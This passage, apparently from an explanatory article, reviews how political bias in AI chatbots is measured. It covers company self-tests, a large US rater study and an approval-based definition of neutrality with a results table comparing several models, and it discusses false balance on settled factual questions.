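OpenAI also tested its own models and said in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any earlier one, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with different political slants, and had a model grade the answers for faults such as covering one side more fully or presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own. An improvement over earlier models does not establish that GPT-5 is neutral. The later GPT-5.5 still argued only for the left in most of its answers to the Washington Post,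 whereas Gemini usually gave both sides.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that the model gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as Grok did, and half as often as the previous version, Llama 3.3. Grok was a doubtful standard of neutrality at the time, because American raters placed xAI's models clearly on the left.

All three companies had reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its scores as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Stray and colleagues criticise the companies for disclosing too little about their test methods, using a single American left-right scale, defining key terms such as "balance" loosely, and not asking people what they thought of the answers. The criticism about disclosure is less fair to Anthropic, which released its test for others to use. Anthropic also conceded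 that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios.

### What readers notice

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025) describes the study for Stanford's business school in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, so the result doesn't depend only on conservative raters.

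Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average. Both Republican and Democratic raters saw the second-strongest left-leaning slant in xAI's models, even though the company advertised unbiased answers. The study came out in May 2025, before xAI's July edits, so it doesn't cover later versions of Grok.

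The researchers then prompted models to take a neutral stance. Raters found these answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them and to consider using the model. On the death penalty, one of Alibaba's models had originally said that the US should abolish it because "human life is always valuable", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and raters considered the answer left-leaning. A Google model with the neutral prompt gave strong arguments for both sides and said that there was no widespread consensus.

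This is good evidence that a prompt can reduce the slant people perceive without any retraining. But the neutral answers also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. Some of the improvement may have come from this cautious tone, and a model could learn to sound careful while still giving one side better arguments. Raters who didn't know the arguments well might miss that.

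Hall also warns that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which is a kind of slant. For example, a neutral answer on free childcare might present the current system as normal and the proposal as needing defence. Hall advises companies to decide which values they consider non-negotiable and to be neutral about the rest.

### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping their approval equal. Suppose that a chatbot could give three answers about free childcare, with invented approval scores from 0 to 1:

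- An endorsement scores 0.75 among supporters and 0.45 among opponents.
- An answer that sets out both cases scores 0.68 and 0.66.
- A refusal scores 0.50 and 0.50.

The refusal treats both groups equally, but both of them prefer the answer with two cases, so the definition rules it out. The other two answers lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, because switching from one to the other would please one group only by displeasing the other. The neutral answer is then the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

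gap = |approval from group 1 − approval from group 2|

Here the gap is 0.30 for the endorsement and 0.02 for the answer that presents both cases, so the second answer is neutral. If approval can shift smoothly from one group to the other, an answer that both groups approve of equally always exists in theory, but researchers can only compare the answers they have.

To apply the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans and found ten Reddit posts about each, ranging from neutral questions to angry statements for or against. Five models answered every post with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote three other versions, one for each side and a balanced one that had a short paragraph from each perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which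 model had written it.

The last column below gives the share of the 20 issues on which each kind of answer came closest to the definition of neutrality:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Most neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
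| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The two GPT-5.4 rows for default and balanced answers are the most useful comparison, because only the instructions differ. Asking for balance raised approval on the conservative side by 0.08 and lowered it on the liberal side by 0.03, which cut the gap from 0.12 to 0.01. The instruction also fixed the answer's length and layout, so fairer content may not account for all of the gain. Only GPT-5.4 wrote balanced answers, so other models might follow the same instruction less well.

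Grok's default answers had almost no gap on average, but only because leans in opposite directions cancelled out. The answers pleased the liberal side more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and the conservative side more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Both sides also approved of Grok's answers less than of the balanced ones, and Grok reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. Some people do like a chatbot that takes sides. One participant praised Grok's answer on gun control for giving its position immediately, without trying to "sugar-coat it".

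In this study, the gap was 0.01 for Grok and about 0.10 for Llama. This doesn't refute Meta's claim that the two were comparable, because Meta counted strongly slanted answers and compared Llama with an earlier Grok. The results show that two models can look similar on one measure of neutrality and different on another.

Participants' approval of balanced answers was, on average, less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the best answers on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70 with both.

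Answers to users' charged posts received significantly less approval than answers to neutral questions on the same issues, especially when the models had no instructions to be balanced. A neutrality test that uses only calm, survey-style questions will probably make a chatbot look better than it is.

The study didn't test what happens when the user replies. Someone who receives a balanced answer on deportation might insist that one side is right, and the model would then have to stay balanced. In Vetto's test of long conversations, Gemini stayed balanced less often than any other model, even though its short answers were balanced. The effect of a system prompt instruction to be balanced might also fade over many turns, as prompted characters do, but nobody has measured this directly.

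### Where the facts favour one side

Giving both sides equal space can mislead people. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, giving each view a paragraph would make a settled question look open. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study rarely had a strong dislike of balanced answers, but those who did were more likely to complain of false balance.

Stray and colleagues respond by limiting the method to questions about values. They asked whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, not whether the climate is changing. Trump's order similarly sets one principle for facts and another for ideology. OMB adds that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

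This works well for the simplest cases, but most policy questions contain both kinds of disagreement. The case for a carbon tax depends on what carbon emissions do to the climate and on how much people today should pay to protect later generations. A sensible answer would give the best estimates once, with their uncertainty, and then set out what supporters and opponents conclude from them. This is harder than writing two paragraphs of equal length, because the model first has to separate the factual claims from the value judgments.

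Hickok doubts that language models can do this at all, arguing that they only reflect patterns in their training data and have no way to determine whether something is true. That goes too far, since some versions of Grok closely matched human fact-checkers, but models still make many factual errors.

Stray and colleagues also suggest that seeking approval from both sides will encourage accuracy, since people will object to falsehoods that help their opponents. They have not tested this, and it would fail in at least two situations: when both sides believe the same falsehood, so neither objects, and when a true statement offends one side. For example, an answer that says Joe Biden legitimately won the 2020 election will probably lose approval from people who think it was rigged, so training a model only to maximise equal approval would reward vague answers about the result.

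Paired prompts raise a similar problem. A model would fail a test of equal effort if it wrote an excellent essay claiming that vaccines are safe and a feeble one claiming that they cause autism, even though the difference reflects the evidence. A tester can avoid this by choosing topics on which informed people disagree, such as health insurance, but someone has to decide which topics qualify.

Hall accepts that some facts and principles should outweigh readers' perceptions of slant, but adds that the line between fact and opinion can move. The researchers planned to test answers on issues where the facts are clear. Hall was concerned that people might see bias even in a chatbot that only reported those facts.
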